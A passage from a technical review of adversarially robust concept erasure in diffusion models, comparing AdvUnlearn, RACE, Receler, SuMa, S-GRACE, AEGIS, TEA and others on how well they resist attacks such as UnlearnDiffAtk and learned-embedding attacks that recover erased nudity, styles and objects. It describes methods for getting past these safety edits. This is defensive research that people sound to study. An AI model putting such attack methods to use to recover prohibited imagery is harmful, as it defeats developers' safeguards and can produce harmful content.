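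Robustness has improved since then, but it still reduces accuracy on undisturbed pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly labelled 75.28% of pictures under attack and 93.6% of undisturbed pictures, while the best ordinary model correctly labelled 99.5% of undisturbed pictures. Across four benchmarks, the robust models trailed ordinary models of the same or a similar design by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 points.

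Adversarial training is harder to apply to concept erasure than to image classification. Someone attacking a classifier has to leave the picture looking the same, so the search for attacks covers a small, well-defined space. Prompts have no such limit, because a prompt that shares no words with the erased concept may still produce it. A slightly altered photograph also keeps its correct label, but no picture is correct for a prompt that asks for an erased concept, so the developer has to choose what the model should do instead.

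### AdvUnlearn's two-level objective

AdvUnlearn, the method in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, takes that target from ESD. Let *c*ₑ be the concept to erase, θ the weights in training and θ\* the original weights. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_u(\theta, c_{adv}) \quad \text{where} \quad c_{adv} = \arg\min_{\lVert c' - c_e \rVert_0 \le k} \ell_{atk}(\theta, c')$$

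$$\ell_{atk}(\theta, c') = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c') - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c_e) \rVert^2\right]$$

The second line defines a successful attack as one that finds an input *c′* at which the edited model predicts the same noise as the original model does for the erased concept. If the two predictions match at every step, the edited model will generate the image that the original would have generated. The constraint under the arg min keeps *c′* close to the concept's name by allowing at most *k* changed tokens, the words or pieces of words that the text encoder takes as input. The outer problem then minimises an unlearning loss ℓᵤ, at first ESD's loss, at *c′*.

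In the example from the previous section, the original model predicted 0.2 without the concept and 0.3 with it, and ESD with η = 1 lowered the second prediction to 0.1. The inner search looks for an input that brings the edited model's prediction back to 0.3. The outer step then applies ESD's loss to that input, pushing the prediction away from the concept again.

In adversarial training for classifiers, the attacker maximises the same error that the defender minimises. AdvUnlearn gives the attacker and defender different losses, so training becomes a bilevel optimisation problem, with the attack as the inner level and the defence as the outer level.

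Training lasts 1,000 rounds. In each round, the program places a new random vector in front of the concept's name, at the point where tokens enter the text encoder, and improves it over 30 steps. It then updates the model's weights once. Because the vector doesn't have to match any word, the search also covers inputs that a user couldn't type.

### From plain ESD to a robust text encoder

AdvUnlearn's final design came from fixing one problem at a time. Each version was used to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4, then tested on I2P prompts with UnlearnDiffAtk, a white-box attack that searches for typed prompts. This attack uses a different loss from the search in training, which makes it a fairer test. NudeNet classified the pictures for nudity, and FID was computed on images generated from 10,000 everyday captions.

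| Version | Part trained | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial training | Denoiser | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| The same with a retain set (AdvUnlearn) | Denoiser | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |
| ESD alone | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |

Adding the search to ESD lowered the ASR by 30 points according to the paper's table, although its text gives "approximately a 20% reduction". But FID rose from 18.18 to 26.48, and images for harmless prompts became visibly less realistic. ESD's loss covers only the erased concept, so it doesn't prevent the rest of the model from drifting. Adversarial training makes this drift worse because it changes the same weights more.

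The remedy was a retain set of 243 harmless prompts, each asking for a photo of some ordinary object. A second term in the outer loss penalises the edited model when its predictions for these prompts differ from the original model's:

$$\ell_u = \ell_{ESD}(\theta, c_{adv}) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{c}}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tilde{c}) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\tilde{c}) \rVert^2\right]$$

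Each round uses five of the prompts, *c̃*, and the weight γ sets their influence. This brought FID back to 19.88 but raised the ASR to 64.79%, only eight points lower than with plain ESD. When the developers trained the denoiser, they could get robustness or good image quality, but not much of both.

They then trained the text encoder instead of the denoiser, which lowered the ASR to 21.13% without worsening FID. The text encoder has fewer parameters, so it trains faster. They also cite research that found that the components controlling what a model draws are concentrated in the text encoder. In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) give the same reason for training only the text encoder. They add that information about a concept is spread widely across the denoiser, so it is hard to remove there without damaging something else.

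The last row of the table complicates this account, because plain ESD applied to the text encoder had an ASR of only 3.52% without any adversarial training. But it ruined the model's images, with an FID of 59.10. It is therefore easy to make the text encoder safe but hard to do so without degrading the images, and the full method gave up some safety to restore image quality. No published comparison includes a text encoder trained with the retain set but without the adversarial search, so it is unknown how much of the final result comes from adversarial training.

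There is indirect evidence that the search matters. When the method's developers cut it from 30 steps to one, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 21.13% to 28.87%. The ASR was also higher, at 37% to 45%, when they replaced the concept's name with the searched vector or added that vector to the name's own vectors.

### How the retain set shifts the result

A method's attack success rate (ASR) can vary widely with how strongly its developer protects harmless images. When AdvUnlearn's weight for this protection, γ, was raised from 0.1 to 0.7, ASR rose from 13.18% to 36.63% and the CLIP score improved from 0.282 to 0.300. The published ASR of 21.13% comes from a compromise setting of 0.3.

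The choice of harmless prompts had an even larger effect. The developers took object names from one of two image collections, ImageNet or COCO, and kept the number of prompts equal. For some versions, they also used a language model to remove prompts that might lead to nudity, such as those mentioning revealing clothes.

| Source of object names | Filtered | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
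| ImageNet | No | 51.41% | 19.09 | 0.301 |
| ImageNet | Yes | 45.07% | 19.10 | 0.299 |
| COCO | No | 38.03% | 18.85 | 0.293 |
| COCO | Yes | 21.13% | 19.34 | 0.290 |

The filter makes sense because retain prompts close to the erased concept would push the model to keep what the rest of the loss is removing. The paper doesn't explain why COCO's objects worked better than ImageNet's, and the reason is less obvious.

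FID hardly changes across these four versions, but the CLIP score falls along with the ASR. The original model's CLIP score was 0.311. FID can stay low when images look realistic but no longer match the prompt, so FID alone understates how much AdvUnlearn weakened the model's ability to follow prompts in exchange for robustness.

SalUn, a rival method, first identifies the weights most involved in a concept and concentrates the fine-tuning there. It had a lower ASR than AdvUnlearn (11.27% against 21.13%), but its pictures were much less realistic, with an FID of 33.62. The two methods matched pictures to prompts almost equally well, with CLIP scores of 0.290 for AdvUnlearn and 0.287 for SalUn.

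ScissorHands (7.04%) and EraseDiff (2.11%) had even lower ASRs, but their FIDs were 128.53 and 233.31. Both models drew much the same picture whatever the prompt said, and a low ASR is of little use if the model can no longer draw other things.

### Styles, objects and other models

Nudity was the hardest concept to erase of those that AdvUnlearn's developers tried. When they erased Van Gogh's style, the ASR was 2%, compared with 36% for ESD, and the FID was 16.96, barely above the original model's 16.70. For churches, AdvUnlearn had an ASR of 6% and an FID of 18.06. ESD's ASR was 60%, while ScissorHands also reached 6% but with an FID of 68.02. AdvUnlearn's ASRs for three other objects were 4% for tench (a fish), 8% for garbage trucks and 14% for parachutes.

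The number of layers that needed training also depended on the concept. Changing the first layer of the text encoder was enough for styles and objects, but robustness for nudity kept improving as more layers were trained. Many prompts lead to nudity without naming it, so a change near the encoder's input may miss some of them.

Because the edit changes only the text encoder, a developer can use the edited encoder in other models built around the same one. The method's developers did this with the nudity version, without further training.

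| Model | ASR, original encoder | ASR, AdvUnlearn encoder | FID, original | FID, AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 95.74% | 16.20% | 16.86 | 19.27 |
| Protogen | 83.10% | 42.96% | 20.63 | 24.47 |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 61.27% | 23.01 | 27.40 |

The edited encoder worked well on version 1.5, which is nearly the same as the model used in training, but much less well on Protogen and DreamShaper, which differ more from it. The encoder's vectors still contain some trace of the concept, and a denoiser that processes them differently may recover it. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) describes a later edit to the text encoder that doesn't use adversarial training and transfers to Flux, a newer model.

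The search makes AdvUnlearn slow. With 30 search steps, one round took 78.57 seconds on a single NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card, or about 22 hours for 1,000 rounds. The one-step version took 12.13 seconds per round, or a little over three hours in all. UCE calculates its edit in less than a minute. Farashah and colleagues criticise AdvUnlearn for both its slowness and its loss of picture quality.

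### The same edit under different attacks

All the success rates above come from UnlearnDiffAtk. AdvUnlearn's developers also tested their finished models with PEZ and PH2P, two other attacks that produce typed prompts, and with CCE, which uses pictures of the erased concept to learn a new embedding vector for it.

| Erased concept | PEZ | PH2P | UnlearnDiffAtk | CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 3.52% | 5.63% | 21.13% | 39.44% |
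| Van Gogh's style | 0% | 0% | 2% | 28% |
| Church | 2% | 4% | 6% | 36% |
| Parachute | 0% | 0% | 14% | 48% |
| Tench | 0% | 2% | 4% | 24% |
| Garbage truck | 4% | 6% | 8% | 44% |

The typed-prompt attacks had success rates for nudity from 3.52% to 21.13%, a sixfold difference on the same model. A fourth such attack, P4D, succeeded 19.72% of the time. P4D minimises the same loss as the search used in AdvUnlearn's training, so its slightly lower rate is unsurprising.

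The learned-embedding attack roughly doubled the rate for nudity and raised it by a much larger factor for the other concepts. The rate rose from 2% to 28% for Van Gogh's style and from 8% to 44% for garbage trucks. Someone who could feed vectors to the model could therefore still produce concepts that seemed almost completely erased under typed prompts. AdvUnlearn's training search also works with vectors, but it covers only those near the concept's name and uses no images.

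*BARRIER* (2026), which follows another group's test set-up, gives AdvUnlearn an ASR for nudity of 3.40% under UnlearnDiffAtk and 66.31% under CCE. The developers had earlier reported 21.13% and 39.44%, so the later test makes the method look much better against typed prompts and much worse against learned embeddings. *UnHype* (2026) also reports 3.40% and describes the test as 95 prompts derived from I2P, scored with NudeNet. The two papers' figures are identical throughout, which suggests that both use the same measurement rather than independent ones.

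### RACE: searching at a single denoising step

Attacks on diffusion models usually optimise over many denoising steps, so repeating them inside a training loop takes a lot of compute. Kim, Min and Yang (2024), in *R.A.C.E*, looked for an attack that needs less. They started from the finding that a diffusion model can act as a classifier. Given a noisy picture and several possible captions, it predicts the noise most accurately with the caption that fits, and a single timestep can be enough to identify that caption.

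They reasoned that one step might also be enough for an attack. On a model from which ESD had erased nudity, they searched for a disturbance at one step only and then used it for the remaining steps. Nudity returned. Their method, RACE, builds this search into ESD's training. If *c* stands for the vectors that the text encoder produces for the concept's name, the inner search is

$$\delta = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le 0.1} \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c + \delta) \rVert^2$$

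The attack looks for a small change, δ, to the vectors *c* that represent the concept's prompt. It minimises the diffusion model's ordinary training loss with the weights fixed, and it can change each number in the vectors by at most 0.1. After ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), training updates the denoiser so that its prediction for *c* + δ matches ESD's usual target for *c*. Over 2,000 to 3,000 updates, this erases both the concept's name and a small neighbourhood of vectors around it.

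Only the model being trained receives the disturbance, and the target still comes from the undisturbed name. When Kim and colleagues instead put the disturbed vectors directly into ESD's loss, the share of nude pictures on ordinary I2P prompts rose from 5% to 8%, and FID worsened from 25.16 to 33.12.

RACE starts from a model already edited with ESD and changes its denoiser without using a retain set. Kim and colleagues tested it on seven concepts with the UnlearnDiffAtk attack.

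| Erased concept | ASR, ESD | ASR, RACE | FID, ESD | FID, RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 36% | 4% | 19.16 | 20.65 |
| Nudity | 80% | 47% | 18.88 | 25.16 |
| Violence | 79% | 68% | 21.55 | 28.71 |
| Illegal acts | 85% | 80% | 21.50 | 24.87 |
| Church | 68% | 38% | 19.68 | 23.92 |
| Golf ball | 16% | 6% | 20.64 | 25.38 |
| Parachute | 60% | 38% | 19.72 | 26.42 |

The nudity result is close to that of the second step in AdvUnlearn's development, where adversarial training of the denoiser without a retain set gave an ASR of 43.48% and an FID of 26.48. Two groups using different search methods found almost the same trade-off, which suggests that the trade-off comes from applying ESD's loss more strongly to the denoiser, not from the details of either search.

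Van Gogh's style is the exception, with a large gain in robustness and little damage. Kim and colleagues suggest that one reason is that they followed ESD's recommendation to change only the cross-attention layers for styles and the other layers for everything else. Another reason may be that concepts overlap inside the model, so erasing the neighbourhood of one also removes parts of others. In a separate test with a classifier, recognition of other objects fell from 57% with ESD to 41% with RACE when parachutes were erased, and from 45% to 35% when golf balls were erased.

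Adversarial training did little to strengthen the erasure of violence and illegal acts. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the keywords they erased. The original model's pictures for each category matched the category's keyword much more closely for "nudity" (a CLIP score of 0.658) than for "violence" (0.533) or "illegal act" (0.526). RACE searches only near the keyword, and a vague keyword may lie far from the prompts that produce the pictures. This seriously limits the method, since many prohibited categories have no single word that describes them.

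Two attempts to improve the trade-off between image quality and robustness each improved one and worsened the other. Penalizing changes to the original weights lowered FID slightly, from 25.16 to 24.42, but raised the nudity ASR from 47% to 62%. Also erasing related words such as "nude" and "bare" lowered the ASR by one point but raised FID to 30.97.

### Receler: adversarial training with small adapters

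Adversarial training for concept erasure predates both of these methods. In *Receler*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023) froze the whole original model and inserted a small trainable network, called an eraser, after each cross-attention layer of the denoiser. Together, the erasers are 0.37% of the denoiser's size. Each one adds a correction to its layer's output, and the erasers are trained to produce ESD's target.

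Receler meets the strict definition of adversarial training, though its adversarial prompts can be mistaken for extra training data. It attaches learnable vectors to the concept's embedding and adjusts them until the edited model's prediction matches the original model's prediction for the concept. AdvUnlearn later used the same attack loss. Receler then holds the vectors fixed while it trains the erasers to resist them. It alternates between these two steps, so each search for adversarial vectors targets the current model.

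Receler protects other pictures with a mask instead of a retain set. The mask marks the regions of a picture that respond most to the concept's words in the cross-attention layers. The training loss penalises any correction outside those regions, so an eraser aimed at cars, for example, should leave the street behind them unchanged.

Huang and colleagues measured what each part contributes, which the AdvUnlearn paper does only partly. They erased the ten CIFAR-10 classes one at a time and tested the models with paraphrased prompts written by ChatGPT, which might describe a jet without using the word "airplane". They used an object detector to judge the pictures.

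| Version | Erased class still appears | Other classes still appear |
|---|---|---|
| ESD's loss on the whole model | 39.4% | 75.2% |
| Erasers only | 34.9% | 77.4% |
| Erasers and mask | 26.3% | 79.8% |
| Erasers and adversarial training | 20.9% | 76.2% |
| All three | 17.6% | 82.1% |

Adversarial training without the mask cut the first figure by 14 points but slightly harmed other classes. Adding the mask reduced the cut to nearly nine points, and the other classes improved. For these objects, at least, adversarial training could increase robustness without harming other pictures, as long as something confined the edit. However, the paraphrases were ordinary prompts, not ones found by searching against the model.

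Receler's results against two actual attacks were less even. The white-box attack P4D still had a 31.2% success rate for nudity, compared with 51.9% against the next best method. The black-box attack Ring-A-Bell succeeded only 1.1% of the time for nudity but 59.2% for violence, so Receler, like RACE, had trouble with violence. A later test in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) supports the Ring-A-Bell result for nudity, with an attack success rate of 1.38% for Receler and 45.68% for ESD.

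Receler's harmless pictures also held up well. After it erased nudity, FID on everyday captions was 14.10, against 14.27 for the original model, and the CLIP score fell only from 31.32 to 31.02. (Huang and colleagues report CLIP scores on a scale a hundred times larger than AdvUnlearn's developers do.)

### What public weights do to these defences

These three methods put their protection in different parts of the model, which affects how easily users can remove it when the weights are public. Receler adds erasers to an otherwise unchanged denoiser, so anyone who downloads the model can remove them. AdvUnlearn changes only the text encoder, which a developer can easily plug into another model, but a user can just as easily put the original encoder back. RACE is the only one of the three that changes the denoiser's own weights.

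Adversarial training does not guarantee that the concept has left the model. AdvUnlearn and RACE train against inputs that pass through the text side of the model, which reveals little about what the denoiser can generate without them. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) reports that robust methods of this kind block adversarial text, but that tests that bypass the text still find the concept's visual features in the model.

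## Have later methods gained robustness without spoiling other images?

AdvUnlearn and RACE made erased concepts harder to recover, but they degraded the model's other images and remained vulnerable to learned-embedding attacks. Later methods change what the adversarial search looks for during training, what replaces the erased concept, or how the edit protects other concepts. Several beat AdvUnlearn and RACE on both robustness and image quality in their developers' own tests. Each still fails against some attack or on some kind of concept, and subjects closely related to the erased concept remain the hardest to protect.

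### Why stronger erasure damages neighbouring concepts

A diffusion model uses many of the same weights to draw related subjects. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of erasing Barack Obama, where a careless edit may also suppress what the model has learned about "person" or "man" and so spoil its pictures of Will Smith.

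A narrower edit does less harm but leaves more of the concept for an attacker to find. In *SuMa*, Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025) measured how far a single edit reaches. They used textual inversion, which learns a new input vector for a concept from example pictures and is also the basis of the CCE attack. One run on Stable Diffusion v1.4 produced a series of vectors that each made the model draw the concept. They picked one at random and erased it with Concept Ablation, a 2023 method that trains the model to draw a general subject, such as a cat, in place of a specific one, such as Grumpy Cat. The other vectors also stopped producing the concept. Their cosine similarity to the erased vector was at least 0.6 (1 means that two vectors point the same way).

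Nguyen and colleagues ran textual inversion again on the edited model and recovered the concept with a new vector, whose similarity to the old ones was only 0.3 to 0.4. They concluded that a concept occupies a subspace, meaning all the combinations of several vectors, and that one edit clears only part of it. CCE still succeeded 85.32% of the time after they erased two such vectors together, but only 3.21% of the time after they erased three.

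Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, saw a similar pattern with ordinary words. The noise that the model predicted for "nudity" was close to its prediction for "naked" but much further from its predictions for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". Erasing "nudity" with ESD also shifted the prediction for "naked" but hardly moved the other three. Li and colleagues argue that ESD could shift all of these predictions only by changing the weights so much that it would also damage unrelated concepts.

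### Erasing several vectors at once

STEREO, a 2025 method, searches thoroughly for ways to bring back an erased concept before making its final edit. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the first stage erases the concept, uses textual inversion to find a vector that still produces it, erases that vector too, and repeats. The second stage returns to the original model and erases all the vectors in a single edit. Only the first stage is adversarial training in the strict sense, because the second doesn't search the final model for remaining weaknesses.

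STEREO's final edit pushes the model away from the concept, as ESD does, without specifying what should replace it. Nguyen and colleagues blame this for the damage to other images. Their method, SuMa, instead moves the concept to a chosen place nearby. They designed it for narrow concepts, such as one celebrity or one breed of dog, which have many close neighbours.

SuMa repeats a similar cycle of erasure and textual inversion but keeps two vectors from each run. The last vector, from step 500, makes the model draw the concept, while an earlier one, from step 50, makes it draw something more general, such as an ordinary robot instead of R2-D2. Moving the concept to these early vectors should need only small changes to the weights, because they are close to it. For R2-D2, the distance was 0.64, compared with 1.23 for the corresponding word.

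Together the early vectors define a reference subspace. SuMa adjusts the key and value matrices *W* in the cross-attention layers so that the concept's outputs fall inside it:

$$L_{sub} = \sum_j \lVert W u_j - P W u_j\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j \lVert W v_j - P W v_j\rVert^2$$

Here *u*ⱼ and *v*ⱼ are the text encoder's outputs for prompts containing the late and early vectors from run *j*, and *P* projects any point onto the reference subspace. If that subspace were the horizontal axis and the output for *u*ⱼ were the point (3, 4), the projection would be (3, 0) and the first term would be 4² = 16. Training reduces the first term towards zero, while the second term keeps the early vectors' outputs in place.

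This loss alone did not stop CCE. The attack learned a new vector that made the edited model draw the concept, although the same vector had no effect on the original. Nguyen and colleagues therefore added Concept Ablation's loss, which acts directly on the noise prediction.

One test compared SuMa with several earlier methods, including DUO (2024), on ten narrow concepts in Stable Diffusion v1.4. DUO edits prohibited pictures into permitted ones, for instance by dressing a nude figure, and trains the model to prefer the permitted version. The table gives CCE's success rate for each of the four categories and the range of FID across them.

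| Method | Dog breed and objects | Celebrities | Van Gogh's style | Characters and Grumpy Cat | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 91% | 86% | 97% | 17.04 |
| RACE | 74% | 78% | 82% | 95% | 21.32–26.34 |
| AdvUnlearn | 76% | 77% | 83% | 95% | 17.53–18.47 |
| DUO | 65% | 73% | 74% | 92% | 17.09–18.31 |
| STEREO | 5% | 2% | 0% | 3% | 26.33–28.04 |
| SuMa | 12% | 9% | 5% | 17% | 17.18–22.34 |

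RACE and AdvUnlearn did little better than the undefended model. The absolute rates depend on how the attack is run. For example, the AdvUnlearn paper reported 28% for Van Gogh under CCE, not 83%. But such differences can't easily explain the large gap between these methods and STEREO or SuMa.

STEREO was the most robust method and had the worst FID in every category. Its FID was 1.4 to 1.7 times that of the ordinary erasure methods in the same test, less than the "nearly double" stated in the paper's text. SuMa was a few points less robust than STEREO but kept FID close to the original model's, except for the characters and Grumpy Cat, where it reached 22.34.

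SuMa's results depend on how far the concept has to move. When Nguyen and colleagues took the early vectors from step 70, which already resembled the target, FID improved in every category, but CCE's success rate rose to between 37% and 83%. Using a general word such as "cat" as the destination gave success rates of 11% to 18%, so the search for a better destination contributed only a few points.

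The SuMa paper tested image quality on 5,000 everyday captions, which cannot show whether a model still draws other spaniels properly after English springers have been erased from it. The paper also reports that SuMa works less well on sexual content, and recommends combining it with DUO for that purpose.

### Getting more from a short search

S-GRACE, introduced in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, is meant to make a much shorter search effective. The attack loss is an average over random noise and denoising steps, so any search must estimate it from samples. AdvUnlearn draws one new sample at each search step, and RACE uses a single sample throughout. The paper compared both approaches with drawing ten samples per step, on models that ESD had only partly edited.

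The vectors found with ten samples produced the pictures closest to the target concept, with an average CLIP score of 26.22. One new sample per step gave 24.97, and a single fixed sample gave 23.79. Searches that use less compute therefore tend to find vectors that represent the concept poorly, and erasing those vectors leaves some of the concept behind.

S-GRACE keeps the single sample but adds a second term to the search:

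$$L_{adv} = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{adv})\rVert^2 + \lambda\left[1 - \mathrm{sim}\left(T(c_e), T(c_{adv})\right)\right]$$

*T* is the original text encoder and sim is cosine similarity. The new term rewards vectors that the encoder places near the concept's name, and it raised the CLIP score from 23.79 to 24.73. It adds little computation because it does not involve the denoiser.

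S-GRACE then trains the text encoder. Training moves the output for each vector found away from the original output for the concept's name, while keeping it close to its own earlier position. This compromise serves as the substitute, so nobody has to choose one. A third term keeps the outputs steady for 16 anchor prompts, which GPT-4 supplies by listing words that often appear with the concept but are unrelated to it.

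The developers changed these parts one at a time when erasing nudity. They used UnlearnDiffAtk as the attack.

| Version of S-GRACE | ASR | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 12.68% | 29.44 | 15.01 |
| 16 searched vectors per round instead of 8 | 11.97% | 29.21 | 15.96 |
| No second term in the search | 73.94% | 31.23 | 13.36 |
| No anchor prompts | 0% | 16.70 | 87.27 |
| No pull towards the earlier position | 0% | 16.04 | 91.12 |

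More searched vectors made the model slightly more robust and its images slightly worse. Without the anchors or the pull towards the earlier position, the attack never succeeded, but the model could no longer produce coherent images of anything. The large effect of the second search term is good evidence that the quality of the search matters as well as the strength of the edit.

The full method was more robust than AdvUnlearn on nudity (attacks succeeded 12.68% of the time, against 21.13%), with almost the same FID and CLIP score. It erased a concept in four minutes, compared with 40 minutes for ESD or STEREO and 19.5 hours for AdvUnlearn. When it erased Van Gogh's style, none of the four sets of test prompts recovered the style, and FID was 13.87, against 14.05 for the original model.

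S-GRACE did worse on broader concepts. UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded 38% of the time for violence and 73% for illegal activity. For both concepts, the search consistently found vectors that generated images of something else, so the training had little of the real concept to erase.

S-GRACE also remained vulnerable to learned embeddings. CCE recovered nudity from it in 59.86% of cases, compared with 57.75% for AdvUnlearn and 71.13% for RACE. The same attack succeeded against STEREO in only 5.63% of cases. S-GRACE's developers attribute the difference to CCE's much more extensive sampling, which finds vectors that their own short search misses.

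### A different starting point for the edit

AEGIS also uses a short search, but it changes the point from which the model moves away. ESD's target subtracts the original model's response to the concept's name. AEGIS replaces the name in that target with a searched vector, *c′*. In each round, one search step adjusts *c′* to reduce

$$\lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c') - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_e)\rVert^2 + \lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c') - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c_e)\rVert^2$$

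This keeps the original model's prediction for *c′* close to both models' predictions for the concept. Li and colleagues expect *c′* to settle near the centre of the group of related words, so that moving away from it weakens all of them, but an appendix contradicts this by describing *c′* as far from that centre. Using *c′* in ESD's target, with no other change, cut UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on nudity from 76.05% to 26.06%. Like AdvUnlearn, AEGIS trains against an adversarial prompt.

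To protect other pictures, AEGIS penalises the distance between the new weights and the original ones and uses no retain set. This penalty often works against the erasure. Let *g*ₑ be the gradient of the erasing loss and *g*ᵣ that of the penalty. When their inner product is negative, the next erasing step would take the weights further from the originals, so AEGIS corrects it:

$$\hat{g} = g_e - \omega\,\frac{\langle g_e, g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r$$

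Suppose a model has two weights and the second has already drifted upwards, so that *g*ᵣ = (0, 1). If *g*ₑ = (1, −2), the next step would lower the first weight and raise the second further. With ω = 1, the corrected gradient is (1, 0), and only the first weight changes. The factor ω starts at 0 so that erasure dominates early in training, and it can rise to 1 later.

Li and colleagues removed or replaced each part in turn when erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4, again with UnlearnDiffAtk as the attack.

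| Version | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 16.70 | 0.311 |
| AEGIS | 8.45% | 17.43 | 0.305 |
| Without the searched target | 52.11% | 17.54 | 0.305 |
| Retain set instead of the weight penalty | 9.93% | 18.15 | 0.295 |
| Weight penalty without the gradient correction | 26.24% | 19.84 | 0.284 |

The searched target provides most of the robustness and barely reduces image quality. The gradient correction improves all three measures, which suggests that the usual trade-off comes partly from two losses interfering during training, not only from concepts sharing weights.

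The paper's comparison with AdvUnlearn is less convincing. Li and colleagues used the version of AdvUnlearn that trains the denoiser, so that every method would change the same component. That version had an ASR of 64.79%, while the recommended version, which trains the text encoder, had reached 21.13% in its developers' tests. The FID and CLIP score reported with the 64.79% match those of the recommended version, so the comparison appears to mix two models.

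Compared with the published figures for AdvUnlearn's recommended version, AEGIS is clearly better only on nudity. Its ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk was 12% for Van Gogh's style and 6% for churches, compared with 2% and 6% for AdvUnlearn, which also had slightly better FID. But AEGIS is much faster, taking 2.01 hours on one graphics card, about twice as long as ESD, while AdvUnlearn took 31.23 hours.

On Stable Diffusion v2.1, which has a different text encoder, the success rate of nudity attacks against AEGIS rose to 26.76%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the edited model is still less useful overall than the original. They tested only attacks that produce typed prompts, so AEGIS's resistance to learned embeddings is unknown.

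### TEA: robustness without searching for attacks

In TEA, Farashah and colleagues train the text encoder without searching for attacks. They had a language model write 50 sexually explicit prompts and five harmless versions of each, such as the same scene with the person in a summer dress. A discriminator learns to distinguish the encoder's outputs for the two kinds of prompt, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. A second loss keeps the outputs for the harmless prompts close to those of the original encoder.

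The method rests on a bound from the theory of domain adaptation:

$$R_{concept} \le R_{harmless} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_H$$

*R* is the probability that a prompt of a given kind yields a prohibited picture. The quantity *d*_H is twice the largest gap that any classifier in a suitable class can achieve between the share of explicit prompts it flags and the share of harmless prompts it flags. If the best classifier flagged 60% of the explicit prompts and 50% of the harmless ones, *d*_H would be 0.2, and explicit prompts could be at most 10 percentage points more likely to yield a prohibited picture. But the bound applies only to prompts from the two distributions being compared, and an attacker can write prompts that resemble neither.

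TEA, which took five seconds to train, was about as robust as AdvUnlearn on three sets of adversarial prompts for Stable Diffusion v1.4, with an average ASR of 1.14% against 1.38%. Its images followed their prompts better, with a CLIP score of 30.72 against 29.17 (the original model scored 31.45). The adversarial prompts were fixed, which is an easier test than a new search against each model. In a separate white-box test with UnlearnDiffAtk, TEA's ASR was 4%.

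Farashah and colleagues also tried aligning only the words that name the concept, instead of every word in the prompt. This gave better images but raised the average ASR from 1.14% to 11.76%. The rest of the prompt still carried traces of the concept, a problem MACE was designed to address.

The same trade-off appeared on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a newer model with a transformer as its denoiser. TEA lowered the average ASR from 42.79% to 7.49%, while two competing methods lowered it only to about 25% but had better FID and CLIP scores. The comparisons on both models omit STEREO. The main tests also omit CCE, so they don't show how well TEA resists learned embeddings.

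### What happens to related subjects

Most of these studies measure image quality on everyday captions, which rarely mention anything close to the erased concept. Farashah and colleagues also ran a more demanding test, erasing one, five or ten celebrities and checking whether a classifier could still recognise 100 others. The classifier recognised 89.8% with the original model, 89.7% after TEA erased one celebrity and 82.6% after it erased ten. The classifier recognised the erased celebrities less than 1% of the time throughout.

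GLoCE, a 2025 method, protected the other celebrities better. For each erased concept, it adds a small module that acts only on the parts of a picture that resemble that concept. But when it erased five or ten celebrities, 5.2% of their pictures were still recognisable. The UnlearnDiffAtk attack succeeded against GLoCE 38% of the time.

Chatthee and colleagues designed Push–Pull with a focus on related subjects. Like UCE, it changes only the key and value matrices in cross-attention. The push makes the new output for a concept less similar to the old one, down to a chosen limit. The pull makes the output keep at least 40% of its original similarity to a general term. If "Barack Obama" started with a similarity of 0.5 to "person", the edited output would have to keep a similarity of at least 0.2. The concept can therefore move to a wider range of outputs than SuMa and UCE allow.

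Push–Pull's developers did not train it against attacks, so they had less reason than most developers to favour their own method in a test of robustness. They erased nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4 with several methods and measured preservation with CMMD, a distance between the edited and original models' pictures for the same everyday prompts. A lower CMMD means less change.

| Method | ASR, UnlearnDiffAtk | ASR, CCE | CMMD |
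|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92% | 69% | 13.94 |
| UCE | 92% | 79% | 4.05 |
| DUO | 47% | 1% | 6.44 |
| STEREO | 8% | 4% | 139.47 |
| Push–Pull | 83% | 20% | 1.43 |

STEREO and DUO were the most robust, but Chatthee and colleagues say both significantly damage preservation. STEREO's CMMD, ten times that of ESD, supports this. DUO changed the model's everyday pictures less than ESD did, though more than UCE or Push–Pull. But it did poorly at erasing celebrities, artistic styles and characters, which agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' results. Chatthee and colleagues suggest that DUO can spoil a picture's appearance without changing its subject.

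CMMD also shows damage that FID can miss, because FID can improve even when the edit has changed what the model draws. One variant of S-GRACE had an FID of 11.98, better than the original model's 14.05. In the S-GRACE and AEGIS papers, STEREO's FID for nudity was less than two points above the original's, which barely reflects the change that Chatthee and colleagues measured.

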